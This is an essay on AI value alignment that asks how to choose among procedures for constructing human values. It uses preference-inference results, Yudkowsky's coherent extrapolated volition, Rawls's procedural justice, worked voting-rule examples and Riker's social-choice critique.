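# Choosing Among Rival Procedures for Constructing Human Values

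## Constructed values and two ways to judge them

An AI system that acts on people's behalf needs some account of what they value. Researchers call the project of supplying this account *value alignment*, and they speak of *value learning* when the system has to infer the account from what people do and say. Some researchers object that the word "learning" wrongly implies that the values already exist. In their view, a person has wishes, habits, principles and regrets, many of them in conflict, but no finished set of values underneath, so somebody has to choose a rule for constructing one. Reasonable people could choose different rules, and the rules could give different values for the same person, with no true values to check them against. That leaves the question of what would make a rule, or its result, a good one. Philosophers of justice and voting theorists have argued about versions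 of this question for much longer than AI researchers have.

Most technical work does not address the issue. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on value alignment and found that 79% neither define nor describe values. Yet 90% treat values as measurable, meaning that they can be recorded as data with negligible loss of precision, and 82% use preferences as a proxy for them. The sample was built from citations to four well-known papers, most of them about training models on human feedback, so the percentages probably describe that tradition better than the whole field. Still, that tradition is large, and measuring values without saying what they are makes most sense if they exist before anyone measures them.

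### What it means to construct a value

On the discovery picture, a person has true values V, a function that scores every way the world could go, and an AI learns a version of them, U. The AI's mistake is the gap between U and V, and a better method shrinks that gap. On the construction picture, there is no V to compare U with, only the output of a *value-construction procedure*, a rule that takes people's attitudes as input and returns a set of values or a ranking of outcomes.

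Part of the case for construction comes from a mathematical result about behaviour. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, an AI watches someone act and infers the reward function behind the actions, which is the score the person gives each action in each situation. People make mistakes, so the AI also needs a theory of how the person's wants lead to her actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this theory a planner. If R is the reward function, p the planner and π the person's behaviour in every situation, then p(R) = π. The AI sees only π, and for any R, some p makes the equation true, because one possible planner outputs π whatever reward function it receives.

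Take a woman who says she wants to give up smoking and then lights a cigarette. She may want to stop and be bad at stopping. She may want the cigarette, and every other thing she does, exactly when she does it. She may want the reverse of everything she does and choose with perfect incompetence. Or she may want nothing, and her hands just move. All four stories fit. (Her saying that she wants to stop doesn't settle it, since that is more behaviour, and it needs interpreting like the rest.)

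Watching the person for longer does not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume the observer knows π perfectly. Preferring the simplest explanation does not help either. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given pair of planner and reward, and some absurd pairs are among the simplest. For example, a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else takes hardly more code than the behaviour itself. Negating both halves of a sensible pair (p, R) also gives a pair that predicts the same behaviour and is about as simple, but implies that the person hates everything she seems to love. This argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since a rigged one could make the sensible pair the shortest. If the language is reasonable, an AI needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are claims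 about the person's reward or planner that no amount of observation supplies.

This is a strong result, but it concerns only what we can infer from behaviour. Each person may still have one true reward function that her behaviour fails to reveal, and Armstrong and Mindermann themselves write of a true decomposition. An obvious next step is to look for that reward function inside the head.

In a 2019 research agenda, Stuart Armstrong proposed synthesizing a person's preferences into a utility function. The introduction to a Future of Life Institute podcast episode about the agenda, *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), presents the approach as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which people build in the assumptions and the method of synthesis, and the AI does most of the inferring. The AI would start with what Armstrong calls partial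 preferences, which are comparisons, within someone's mental model of the world, between situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich and being poor. It would collect the partial preferences a person already has and those she would form on hearing a short hypothetical question. The question has to be short because a long one could create the preference it asks about. The AI would then weight each preference by its intensity, group similar ones together, extend each group to situations the person has never thought about, and add everything up by weight.

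At this point the procedure uses *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about which preferences to have, or about how to interpret or combine them. If someone wishes she were more generous, her generous impulses get more weight in the sum, although a vague wish need not outweigh a strong love for a particular person. The result is a single utility function for one person at roughly one time, which gives every outcome a score.

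Armstrong writes that this function is "constructed, rather than deduced or discovered". His reason is partly practical. Some moral theories hold that a unique correct function exists, but none provides an effective method for finding it, and he thinks it would be highly dangerous to build an AI on the assumption that such a method will be found. Looking at mental models avoids the result about behaviour but still requires normative assumptions, because, as Armstrong acknowledges, counting these particular mental events as the person's preferences is itself such an assumption.

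The attitudes that go into constructed values still constrain the result. Armstrong's procedure would discard or qualify a preference that rests on a factual error. If someone wants to date a certain person only because she wrongly expects it to make her happy and respected, her utility function would value happiness and respect, and the AI would steer her away from the date. But if she is a bigot, her utility function will be bigoted too, because Armstrong explicitly aims to synthesise the preferences of a real person, not a philosopher's ideal.

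In *Reducing Goodhart*, a sequence of five posts, Charlie Steiner goes further than Armstrong's practical point and argues that human beings have no V. He is responding to a common use of Goodhart's law, the observation that pushing hard on a measure tends to separate it from the thing it used to measure, as when a school raises test scores by teaching only the questions on the test. Applied to value learning, the law seems to imply disaster, because U will always differ a little from V and a powerful AI will drive the two apart. Steiner replies that humans are physical systems, and anyone who wants to attribute values to such a system must first choose a model of it. That means deciding which atoms count as the person, what to make of her saying different things on different days, and how her wishes carry over to circumstances nobody has ever faced.

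Several models can fit the same person. In the last post, *Goodhart: Endgame*, Steiner treats them as acceptable descriptions of one system, whereas someone who believes in true values would treat them as rival guesses about a single hidden fact. It follows that we can only compare inferred values with other inferred values, not check them against real ones. Steiner still thinks some models are better than others, and he judges them by whether people would want an AI to model them that way. He accepts that this test is circular, since the AI has to use some model to infer that meta-preference too.

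Someone who believes in true values has a decent answer to this. Surveyors have to choose a coordinate system before they can record where two towns are, but the distance between the towns doesn't depend on that choice. Similarly, choices in the method of inference don't by themselves show that the thing inferred depends on them. Steiner needs the stronger claim that even complete knowledge of a brain would leave several readings of its owner's wants open, with nothing further to decide between them. He makes that claim, and the examples make it plausible, but it is a philosophical position that he has not proved. Choosing among procedures is hardest for someone who accepts it.

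"Constructed" also has a related sense that is easy to confuse with this one. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people construct their preferences out of reasons and values. For example, someone deciding whether to emigrate forms her preference by weighing political freedom against material security, perhaps for the first time. One could accept all of this and still believe in true values, by holding that the values she weighs are already facts about her, which an AI could learn. In this account the person does the constructing, whereas for Armstrong and Steiner at least part of it happens in a procedure that somebody else designed.

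### Extrapolation and aggregation

These procedures usually do two jobs. *Extrapolation* works out what a person would value under improved conditions, such as more information or more reflection. *Aggregation* combines several values, or several people's values, into one result. Armstrong's weighted sum aggregates a single person's values. He sets aside how to combine different people's utility functions, except to remark that one could weight them on some semi-plausible scale and add them.

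The best-known proposal that does both jobs for everyone at once is an older one, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, in which Yudkowsky (2004) asked what a superintelligent AI should do on humanity's behalf. He started with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, when it is actually in box B. Giving him box A honours his decision, but in an ordinary sense he wanted box B, and Yudkowsky calls what he wanted in that sense his volition. We find it by asking what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

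With two boxes the step is so short that hardly anyone notices it, but it quickly gets longer in other cases. Suppose Fred has decided to kill Steve, and tells himself that Steve is a danger to others, when the real cause is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become a person who doesn't hate. Yudkowsky would extrapolate a Fred with less hatred, find that this Fred is horrified by the plan, and leave the murder out of Fred's volition. This result depends on a judgment about which of Fred's attitudes should reshape the others, rather than on a missing fact about the world. Yudkowsky uses "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as he is now. At long distances, the present Fred would find his own volition incomprehensible.

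The full proposal applies this to humankind. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be and had grown up further together, and it would act where the resulting wishes agree. Yudkowsky calls this agreement coherence, and it depends on how strong and clear the wishes are as well as how many people share them. A weak and confused preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%, and the AI would need more agreement to steer the world towards a specific future than to rule one out. Voting theorists usually work with a *profile*, which lists every group member's ranking but not how strongly anyone feels. The two jobs also overlap in Yudkowsky's scheme, since people who "grow up together" in the extrapolation influence each other before anyone combines their wishes.

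Yudkowsky meant all this as a first step. Once the AI had an approximation of humanity's volition, it would ask what procedure humanity would want it to use, and it might replace the original with something quite different. If humanity would want the original, that procedure would be *self-ratifying*, meaning that the result of applying it supports its own use. But because "one cannot bootstrap from a vacuum," as Yudkowsky puts it, the AI has to start from some procedure that the programmers have already written.

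### The cake, the trial and the bet

Suppose an AI has run one of these procedures and produced a set of values. We can judge those values in two ways. An *outcome standard* evaluates them by their content, however they came about. A *procedural standard* counts them as good because they came from correctly following the right procedure. People can also make an *outcome judgment*, a verdict that a particular result is acceptable, unacceptable or better than another, without having a general standard to derive it from. Yudkowsky's idea of a Last Judge, who would look at the extrapolated future and say yes or no before the AI acted on it, relies on such judgments.

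The usual way to introduce the relation between procedures and outcomes is through examples from the philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) begins with some people dividing a cake, where the fair division is an equal one. If one of them cuts the cake and takes the last piece, he will cut it equally, because that gets him the largest share he can secure. Rawls calls this perfect procedural justice because the standard for the right outcome is set before the cake is cut, and the procedure is sure to meet it.

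A criminal trial also has a prior standard, namely that the court should convict the defendant if and only if he committed the offence. No rules of evidence guarantee this result. The court can follow the law correctly, with nobody at fault, and still convict an innocent man. This is imperfect procedural justice, and Rawls thinks that most cases of practical interest lack the kind of perfect procedure that exists for dividing a cake.

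Gambling can be an example of pure procedural justice. If people make a series of bets voluntarily and without cheating, and each bet has an expected gain of zero, then whatever distribution of cash they end up with is fair, or at least not unfair. No independent criterion for the right result exists, so nobody could have said beforehand that Anna ought to finish with forty and Ben with ten. But the procedure is fair, and its fairness passes to the result. *Procedure-Based Substantive Equality*, a philosophical discussion of the idea, attributes its persuasiveness to this transfer of fairness.

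Rawls requires that the players actually make the bets, because almost any distribution of the money *could* have come from fair gambling. If that possibility were enough, almost any distribution would be fair. The circumstances in which people start to play must also be fair. When Rawls applies the idea to the distribution of income and wealth, this condition becomes a requirement for a just constitution and just economic institutions. He adds that the procedure makes an outcome just only if the outcome falls "within a certain range", so some limit on outcomes remains even where the procedure alone supposedly determines what is just.

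*Fidelity*, the degree to which a system carries out its chosen procedure exactly, matters for different reasons in the three cases. For the cake and the trial, it is a means to a result that is right by a standard independent of the procedure. It always produces that result for the cake and usually does for the trial. The bets have no independent standard. Their final distribution is fair only because the procedure was followed, so it is no longer fair if somebody cheats.

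Value learning, as most researchers picture it, resembles a trial. The person's true values correspond to the defendant's guilt or innocence, and the learning method corresponds to a court, which can go wrong even when it works as designed. If there are no true values, the comparison fails because there is no fact for the method to get wrong. The bets then look like the right model, since correct execution would make the result right. Rawls says that if someone asks in the abstract which of two distributions of goods among known individuals is better, apart from the system that produced them, there is no answer. Someone who agrees with Steiner can say much the same about two candidate sets of values for the smoker. On this view, neither set is truly hers apart from a way of modelling her, so an AI that has executed its procedure correctly seems to have made no identifiable mistake.

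This conclusion appeals to anyone building such a system because it turns a question about what is good into one about whether a program ran properly. One of Rawls's conditions causes some trouble for it, because Fred never actually reflects for years and sheds his hatred. The AI only calculates what would happen if he did. A defender can reply that the procedure is the calculation, which the AI really does perform. Whether this reply works depends on why the bets were fair. If the gamblers' consent was an important part of the reason, the predicted consent of an imaginary Fred looks like a poor substitute.

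The larger problem is that the absence of true values meets only one of the two conditions for pure procedural justice. Rawls requires that there be no independent criterion for the right result *and* that there be a correct or fair procedure. Gamblers can confirm the second condition before the first bet, without any view about who should win, by checking that the odds are even and that everyone is playing willingly. The argument for constructed values provides no way to show that a procedure is correct or fair. On this argument, some procedure must make the values, but it could be any *admissible procedure*, meaning one that has passed all the tests applied so far and remains a candidate.

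There may be many rival procedures. Armstrong says that his synthesis has many degrees of freedom, and he hopes that they won't matter much so long as every version avoids disaster. Yudkowsky concedes that "the choice of grounding mechanism makes a difference", and that different satisfactory starting points may lead to different final procedures, each optimal by its own criterion. He says he can live with that provided people end up in a nice place to live, which is an outcome judgment. Without such a proviso, a procedural standard can't settle cases of *divergence*, in which reasonable procedures give different results from the same input. An AI could follow one procedure perfectly and arrive at one set of values for Fred, while another AI followed a different procedure just as faithfully and arrived at an incompatible set. Each result would be right by the procedure that produced it. Rawls's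 account of the bets gives no way to choose between them, because it assumes the players have already agreed on a game.

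## How the same attitudes can yield different values

Armstrong hopes that the free choices in his synthesis won't matter much. If he is right, two careful designers could pick different procedures and still get roughly the same values. Whether he is right depends on the people and the procedures, so no general argument settles it. But small worked examples show that procedures can produce different values even when we know everyone's attitudes in full and nobody makes a mistake. In these examples, the differences arise from how the procedures combine different people's values, combine one person's values, order the steps, and work out what someone would think after reflection.

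### Fifty-five people, five winners

In *Making Voting Equitable*, the mathematician Joseph Malkevitch (2022) works through an election in which 55 people rank five options, with no ties, and only six different rankings occur. He had been giving this election to his students since at least 1999, when his course page *Who Should Win This Election* asked them to name the winner and then say what method they had used.

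| Number of people | Ranking, best to worst |
| :--- | :--- |
| 18 | A, D, E, C, B |
| 12 | B, E, D, C, A |
| 10 | C, B, E, D, A |
| 9 | D, C, E, B, A |
| 4 | E, B, D, C, A |
| 2 | E, C, D, B, A |

The options could be candidates for an office or policies for an AI to follow, and the arithmetic would be the same.

*Plurality* counts only first choices. A gets 18, B 12, C 10, D 9 and E 6, so A wins, even though the other 37 people all put A last.

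A *two-way runoff* keeps the two options with the most first choices, here A and B, and compares them on every ballot. The 37 people who put A last all prefer B to A, so B wins 37 to 18.

*Repeated elimination*, known in many elections as ranked-choice voting, removes the option with the fewest first choices, moves each of its ballots to that voter's next remaining choice, and repeats. E goes out first. Four of its ballots move to B and two to C, which leaves A with 18, B with 16, C with 12 and D with 9. D goes out next, and its nine ballots move to C, which then has 21. B, which won the runoff, now has the fewest ballots and goes out third. All 16 of its voters prefer C to A, so C beats A by 37 to 18.

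The *Borda count* gives an option one point for every option below it on a ballot, so a first place is worth four points and a last place nothing. Taking the table's rows in order, we get a score for D of (18 × 3) + (12 × 2) + (10 × 1) + (9 × 4) + (4 × 2) + (2 × 2) = 136. E scores (18 × 2) + (12 × 3) + (10 × 2) + (9 × 2) + (4 × 4) + (2 × 4) = 134. No other option reaches 110, so D wins.

*Pairwise majority*, or Condorcet's method, selects the option, if there is one, that would beat each of the others in a straight contest. E beats A by 37 to 18, B by 33 to 22, C by 36 to 19 and D by 28 to 27. (Malkevitch's table misprints the result against D as 37 to 18.) E therefore wins, although it has the fewest first choices.

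No voter changed their mind between these counts or voted tactically. The rules use different facts about the ballots, and it is hard to say that any of them uses the wrong facts. *Voting and Elections*, a column from the American Mathematical Society, presents the same example to show that each method has an appealing explanation, but that the example undermines the usual idea that the winner follows naturally from what the voters want.

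Some of these disagreements are much deeper than others. D and E are nearly tied. If just one of the twelve people who rank B, E, D, C, A had put D above E, D would have won under both the Borda count and pairwise majority. But A leads comfortably on first choices and loses every head-to-head contest by more than two to one, so no small change to the ballots would reconcile plurality with the pairwise result. Different rules can also produce the same winner. E also wins if voters give one point to each of their top three options, because E is in the top three on all 55 ballots, and it wins under a method that repeatedly eliminates the option with the most last places.

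The example is contrived, but the winner of a real election can also depend on the procedure. According to *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023), plurality, repeated elimination and the Borda count each gave a different winner in the 2009 election for mayor of Burlington, Vermont. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) raises the same concern about AI, warning that different ways of aggregating values may favour different stakeholders and lead to different versions of alignment for the same system.

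The rankings leave out how strongly people feel. The 18 people may love A while the other 37 only mildly dislike it, or the 37 may be terrified of it. Malkevitch mentions a ballot that would help, on which each voter divides 100 points among the options as she likes. Yudkowsky's proposal also takes strength of feeling into account. This information is surely relevant, and it might persuade someone to drop a rule that ignores it. But it would not settle the result, because the strengths still have to go into some formula, and even the case of a single person shows that more than one is available.

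### One person, two values

Suppose a woman is choosing between two jobs. She cares about achievement and about her friendships, and we somehow know how well each job would serve each value on a scale from 0 to 10. Job X scores 10 for achievement and 1 for friendship. Job Y scores 5 for both. If we add the scores, X wins by 11 to 10. If we judge each job by its lower score, Y wins by 5 to 1.

Addition assumes that enough of one value can make up for a shortage of the other, while taking the minimum assumes that a life is only as good as its worst part. Both ideas have some appeal. Plenty of people have accepted a few lonely years for the sake of great work, and plenty of others think that no career is worth having almost no friends. But both procedures also produce awkward rankings. Addition would rank a job scoring 20 and 0, if the scale went that high, above one scoring 10 and 9. Taking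 the minimum would rank Y above a job scoring 10 and 4.

Armstrong considers both operations in his agenda. His default is the weighted sum, which he expects to produce compromises between conflicting preferences. He imagines an altruist with murderous tendencies who does charity work and plays aggressive online games. The games satisfy the second preference without getting in the way of the first. This combination might score 9 and 8 on the scale above, which beats X and Y under either operation. The woman has no such option, and her compromise, Y, loses under the weighted sum.

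For some preferences, Armstrong suggests that a smoothed minimum might work better than a sum. He has in mind what he calls identity preferences, which concern the person herself, such as wanting to understand black holes as opposed to wanting somebody to understand them. They seem to him more fragile than preferences about the rest of the world. A smoothed minimum stays close to the lowest score but still responds a little to the others. He doesn't commit himself to a formula, but a common one for two scores a and b is

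S = −(1/k) × ln[(e^(−ka) + e^(−kb)) / 2]

where k is a positive number that controls how far the lower score dominates. When k is very large, S is practically the minimum. When k is close to zero, S is practically the average, which always ranks two jobs in the same order as their sum. With k = 1, X gets about 1.7 and Y gets 5, so she should take Y. With k = 0.01, X gets about 5.4 and Y still gets 5, so she should take X. The verdict flips at roughly k = 0.05. Choosing a smoothed minimum therefore doesn't settle which job is better for her, because somebody still has to choose k.

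Plain addition involves a similar implicit choice, since it requires both values to be on a common scale. If friendship counts for more than 1.25 times as much as achievement, the weighted sum favours Y as well. Armstrong says one might normalise the preferences by some general principle, or look for the trade-offs in the person's own mental models. He thinks the exchange rate in the person's own mind should ultimately determine how her preferences combine.

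This answer works if the woman has a settled view about how much friendship she would give up for how much achievement. Most of the candidate formulas will conflict with that view, so we can discard them. People do seem to have views like this about familiar choices. But the answer doesn't help when she has no settled exchange rate, or gives a different one each time the question comes up, and those are the cases in which her values needed constructing.

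A related difficulty arises when a desire conflicts with a meta-preference. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines Harriet, who feels a sadistic desire for her co-worker to fail and suffer, and wishes she didn't. Yudkowsky would presumably leave the sadism out of her volition, just as he leaves out Fred's plan to kill Steve. Under Armstrong's weighting, some of the sadism could survive if the desire were strong and the wish weak. Carlsmith asks why the wish should have any special authority, since it is also just a desire. Most people will feel that Harriet's wish is the better guide to what she values, but it is hard to tell how much of that feeling comes from a view about meta-preferences and how much from disapproval of sadism.

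### Inferring first or voting first

People who agree on how to extrapolate and how to aggregate can still get different results if they do the two in different orders. The simplest model is a legal case in List and Pettit's *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), in which three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, he is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and his conduct breached it.

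| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge reasons well. If they vote only on the verdict, they find the defendant not liable by two votes to one. If they instead vote on whether there was a valid contract and whether the defendant breached it, a majority says yes to each, so under the law he is liable. In *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* (2006), List calls the first method the conclusion-based procedure and the second the premise-based procedure.

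The conflict arises because different judges make up the two majorities, and only Judge 3 belongs to both. In another, more extreme case from List and Pettit, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that the sacrifice is worth making only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these claims and accepts the other two. All three therefore oppose the sacrifice, but each claim has a two-to-one majority, so the group will buy the guard if it votes on the claims first.

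The opposite can happen when any one of several reasons would be enough. List describes legislators who all want to protect a natural habitat, some for its beauty, others for its biodiversity, its religious significance or the tourists it attracts. No single reason has majority support, so a premise-based procedure would leave the habitat unprotected.

This bears on value construction because drawing out what follows from a judge's beliefs is a very modest kind of extrapolation, and voting is a kind of aggregation. Letting the judges reason before they vote corresponds to extrapolating each person first and then combining the results. Yudkowsky mostly uses this order, although the people in his extrapolation also influence one another.

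In *CEV*, a forum post about Yudkowsky's proposal, Armstrong argues that the reverse order would be much better, constructing humanity's coherent volition first, while people are still fairly close together, and extrapolating it afterwards. He points out that a fundamentalist Christian, a total utilitarian, a Marxist and an extreme libertarian may behave in much the same way in everyday life. Their ideologies are a poor guide to whether they are rude or kind. They differ more when they vote or give to charity, and each one's ideal universe would be hell for the others. Extrapolation moves people towards those ideals, so agreement gets harder to find the further it goes.

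Two replies under the post disagree. One says that extrapolation should mostly put people in concrete situations, where their abstract ideals would have less influence. The other predicts that people will compromise more as they develop, as they have tended to do historically, so agreement would be easier after extrapolation. Somebody objects that the proposal is an algorithm, not a continuation of historical trends. These arguments all depend on whether reflection brings people together or drives them apart, which is partly an empirical question and partly depends on what kind of reflection the designers have in mind.

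The court case doesn't depend on that question. The judges learn nothing new, don't change their minds, and draw only a trivial inference, yet the order still decides the verdict. So the order can matter even when extrapolation adds nothing to what people already think.

Richer extrapolation could remove the conflict, however. The two procedures give different verdicts on the defendant only because the judges disagree about both claims. If better evidence convinced all three that the contract was valid, each judge's verdict would match her view about the breach, and both procedures would give the same answer. An AI that supplied people with many more facts might resolve many such conflicts. Those most likely to remain are the ones where people disagree about at least two claims that facts alone don't settle, such as whether an animal's pain matters as much as a person's and whether a painless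 death harms the animal.

Groups also have more than two ways to respond. As List and Pettit note, a court that wants consistent judgments can keep the verdict most judges support and overrule the majority on one of the claims. It then has to decide which claim to overrule.

Order can matter within a single person as well. Yudkowsky's AI would ask whether Fred wants a desire included in his volition before it asks what sort of AI an extrapolated Fred would want. If it extrapolated Fred first and let the wiser Fred decide which of his old desires to include, it might well end up with a different set of desires.

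### Where reflection leads

Even without aggregation, extrapolation can lead from the same attitudes to different values. Carlsmith discusses the view that what is valuable for someone is whatever an idealised version of her would value, usually a version with full information. He points out that even if she eventually learned every fact, read every book and had every experience, she might end up with very different values depending on the order in which she did so. Ordinary life often works this way. In his example, someone meets Suzy, who loves the Stoics, is interested in cryptocurrency and is about to start a medical residency. He moves to Delaware with her, reads Seneca and starts spending time with libertarians. If he had met someone else that year, he could have become a rather different person.

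He also describes a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns, to her dismay, that it would convert her too. The book contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. If her idealisation includes reading it, the procedure constructs egoistic values for her; otherwise, it probably constructs altruistic ones. The novel may be brainwashing, or it may show her a more compelling way to live. She knows that after reading it she would say it had opened her eyes, but that doesn't reassure her.

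Adding a second book shows how the order of reading could affect the values of even someone who reads everything. Suppose a memoir makes altruists so committed that no novel can change their values, but has no effect on egoists. If an altruist reads the novel first, she becomes an egoist, and the memoir doesn't change her back. If she reads the memoir first, she remains an altruist after reading the novel. Either way, she has read the same two books and knows the same things.

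Carlsmith considers a general test for telling insight from manipulation, but it wouldn't exclude the novel. The test treats persuasion as suspect if it would have worked whatever its content. This plausibly rules out a hypnotic pattern of pixels that could convince someone of anything, but not the novel, which converts people through its content. The test also casts doubt on an attachment most people would want to keep, love of their home town, because they would have become attached to a different place if they had grown up there.

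In science, we could ask which way of thinking more reliably leads to the truth. But on the view Carlsmith is examining, there is no independent truth about the altruist's values that her reading could lead her to. With full information, she would know exactly what the novel would do to her, but that knowledge wouldn't settle whether to count the result as an improvement.

Yudkowsky anticipated part of this problem. He uses "spread" for cases where a person's extrapolated volition is unpredictable, and he accepts that different possible future Freds would probably write different AIs. Extrapolating Fred's wish to be a better person can increase the spread if he is unsure what kind of person to become. It can also reduce the spread. For example, someone who can't decide between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if he were nicer. When there is too much spread, the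 AI is not supposed to guess. In a later clarification, Yudkowsky says that if the extrapolation could settle into several end points ("multiple attractors"), the AI should keep acceptable options open and not choose among them itself.

That precaution is sensible, but it works only if the AI first finds the attractors. A procedure that always puts the novel before the memoir will predict an egoist with high confidence, and one that always reverses the order will predict an altruist with the same confidence, with no spread in either prediction. The AI will find the disagreement only if it tries both orders, so the designers must already have decided that both are legitimate ways for this woman to reflect.

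Carlsmith allows that a wide range of procedures might converge after enough reflection, and that even if they don't, a person's idealised selves may still have a good deal in common. Few of them, for example, are likely to devote themselves to eating bricks or making as much helium as possible. This kind of agreement could rule out many bad results, but it wouldn't help the altruist decide about the novel, because it rules out neither of her possible selves.

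Some recent work does not rely on convergence. *Positive Alignment* (2026) proposes designing AI around human flourishing, without assuming that flourishing can be extrapolated to a coherent end point. It aims to support many actors with different goals, and expects the target to change over time. An AI of this kind might not have to predict whether the woman will end up an egoist or an altruist. But it would still have to serve egoists and altruists at once, and it would need some way to combine their goals when they conflicted.

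## Whether disagreement between procedures makes a result arbitrary

An AI's values may seem arbitrary if they depend on which procedure its designers picked. "Arbitrary" can mean at least four things here, and disagreement between procedures supports some of these charges much better than others.

A result may be *random*, like the choice of a restaurant by coin toss. It may be *unreasoned*, if nobody had a reason for the choice that produced it, as when a designer uses a formula only because it was her software's default. It may be *underdetermined*, if the inputs allow more than one result and something else settles which one is chosen. Or it may be *manipulable*, if whoever picks the rule can pick it to get the result she wants.

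A result can be arbitrary in one sense without being arbitrary in others. Counting first choices always gives the same winner from the same ballots, so the result isn't random, even if it poorly reflects what people want. Courts that draw jurors by lot use randomness for a good reason. Suppose a club adopted the Borda count ten years ago, after a careful debate and before anyone knew who would stand for president. The club didn't act without reason or rig anything, but its latest election could still be underdetermined if the same ballots would have produced a different president under a rule the club could just as reasonably have adopted.

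Disagreement between procedures directly shows only that people's attitudes don't fully determine the result. It also makes the result easier to manipulate, but a manipulator needs control over the rule and a good idea of what everyone prefers. Politicians often lack at least one of these, whereas an AI developer that collects people's preferences before deciding how to combine them would have both.

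### Riker's argument against a popular will

The American political scientist William Riker made the best-known attempt to draw a damaging conclusion from divergence, in his book *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982). By populism he meant the view that policy ought to be what the people want as a body, and that the people are free when their wishes are law. This view is empty, as Ingham (2013), in *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control*, explains Riker's position, unless there is something that the people want as a body and voting can discover it. Riker's argument that voting can't do so has roughly these steps:

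1. Several voting rules are reasonable, and each of them violates some reasonable standard of fairness.
2. These rules can give different results from the same preferences.
3. Nothing shows that one of them is the true way to combine preferences.
4. So when the rules differ, the result depends on the rule as well as on what people want.
5. We usually can't tell when this has happened.
6. So we can't treat the result of a vote as the will of the people.

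The first step relies on a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow, who proved that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options satisfies every condition on a short list of plausible ones. Examples like the 55-person election prove the second step. Riker also had a real example, in which scientists planning a 1977 mission to Jupiter and Saturn ranked the possible sets of spacecraft trajectories. Kurrild-Klitgaard (2014) recounts in *Empirical social choice* that two ways of combining their rankings picked one set, two others picked a different set, and plurality would have picked a third.

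Riker imagined an observer, Zeus, who knows every voter's true tastes. Even Zeus couldn't predict the group's choice without also knowing the voting method. Steiner makes a similar claim about complete knowledge of a single brain. Dowding (2006) later defended Riker in *Can Populism Be Defended?*, pointing out that we can't measure the correct result of a vote without using some rule, so we can't test the rules against it. We can only choose among them by other criteria.

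The fifth step is weaker. Riker supported it by arguing that voters may misrepresent their preferences and that whoever sets the agenda may arrange the options to suit themselves. He concluded that all results are meaningless, even the honest ones, because we can't reliably tell which were manipulated. Dowding agrees with Riker's critics that some of Riker's statements here rest on a fallacy. It is like inferring that you can never be sure what your wife has said because you aren't sure what she just said.

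People who build values for an AI are also in a better position than Riker's observer. If they have the full profile, they can apply every rule to it and see whether the results differ. This assumes that people reported their preferences honestly, or that the AI could read them in some other way. The developers would then know which results were underdetermined and wouldn't need to suspect the others, although Riker's fourth step would still apply to the underdetermined ones.

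### Which step the critics reject

Part of Jules Coleman and John Ferejohn's reply to Riker, in *Democracy and Social Choice* (1986), concerns what a popular will is. Riker treats it as something a voting rule makes out of preferences, so if several rules are equally good, there are several equally good "wills" and no reason to defer to any of them. A populist may instead hold that there is a fact about the common good, independent of any vote, and that votes are people's judgments about it. A voting rule is then a fallible way of finding out that fact. If two rules disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but there can still be a fact about the common good, just as a room still has a temperature when two thermometers disagree.

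This reply accepts that rules diverge but denies that the sixth step follows. Political theorists call the view behind it epistemic, because it treats voting as a source of knowledge. Dowding thinks Riker never really attacks this view. In Rawls's terms, it makes an election resemble a trial. The reply is a serious option for anyone who believes in true values, but it doesn't help someone who thinks an AI's values have to be constructed, because on that view there are no true values already there for the procedures to detect.

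Gerry Mackie's *Democracy Defended* (2003) attacks the second step more directly. Mackie accepts that reasonable rules can disagree, but argues that they usually agree when applied to people's actual preferences. His *The Reception of Social Choice Theory by Democratic Theory* (2009) repeats the claim that the common rules diverge in contrived examples and tend to converge on real ones. He also thinks Riker greatly exaggerated how often people manipulate votes. He partly rejects the third step as well, because he argues that the Borda count is a better rule than its rivals.

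Dowding accepts more of Riker's argument than the others do. To explain why, he adapts an example of Mackie's about a caterer who will serve only one drink at a reception for nine people. The five from the Business School all rank beer first and coffee second. The other four are theologians who don't drink alcohol, and they rank coffee first and beer last, below water, tea, milk and pop. Beer wins by pairwise majority, since five of the nine prefer it to every other drink. Coffee wins the Borda count by 40 points to 25, because Borda scores also reflect how low the theologians rank beer. So far, the example seems to support Borda.

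But suppose the caterer adds wine, gin, whisky and vodka to the list. The Business School ranks all four between beer and coffee, while the theologians put them below beer. Beer now wins the Borda count by 61 to 56, although nobody has changed their mind about beer or coffee. An organiser who wanted alcohol at the party could get it by persuading the caterer to offer a longer list. The theologians could respond by dishonestly ranking beer below the spirits, which would make coffee the winner again.

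Most people will sympathise with the theologians whichever list the caterer offers, because we think their refusal to drink alcohol deserves special protection. That is a judgment about outcomes, and no system that gives everyone's ranking equal weight will reliably provide that protection. Dowding argues that our sympathy has nothing to do with which rule represents the will of the group. Strength of feeling doesn't explain it either. If the five were alcoholics, they might crave alcohol more than the theologians would mind having nothing to drink, and we would probably still side with the theologians.

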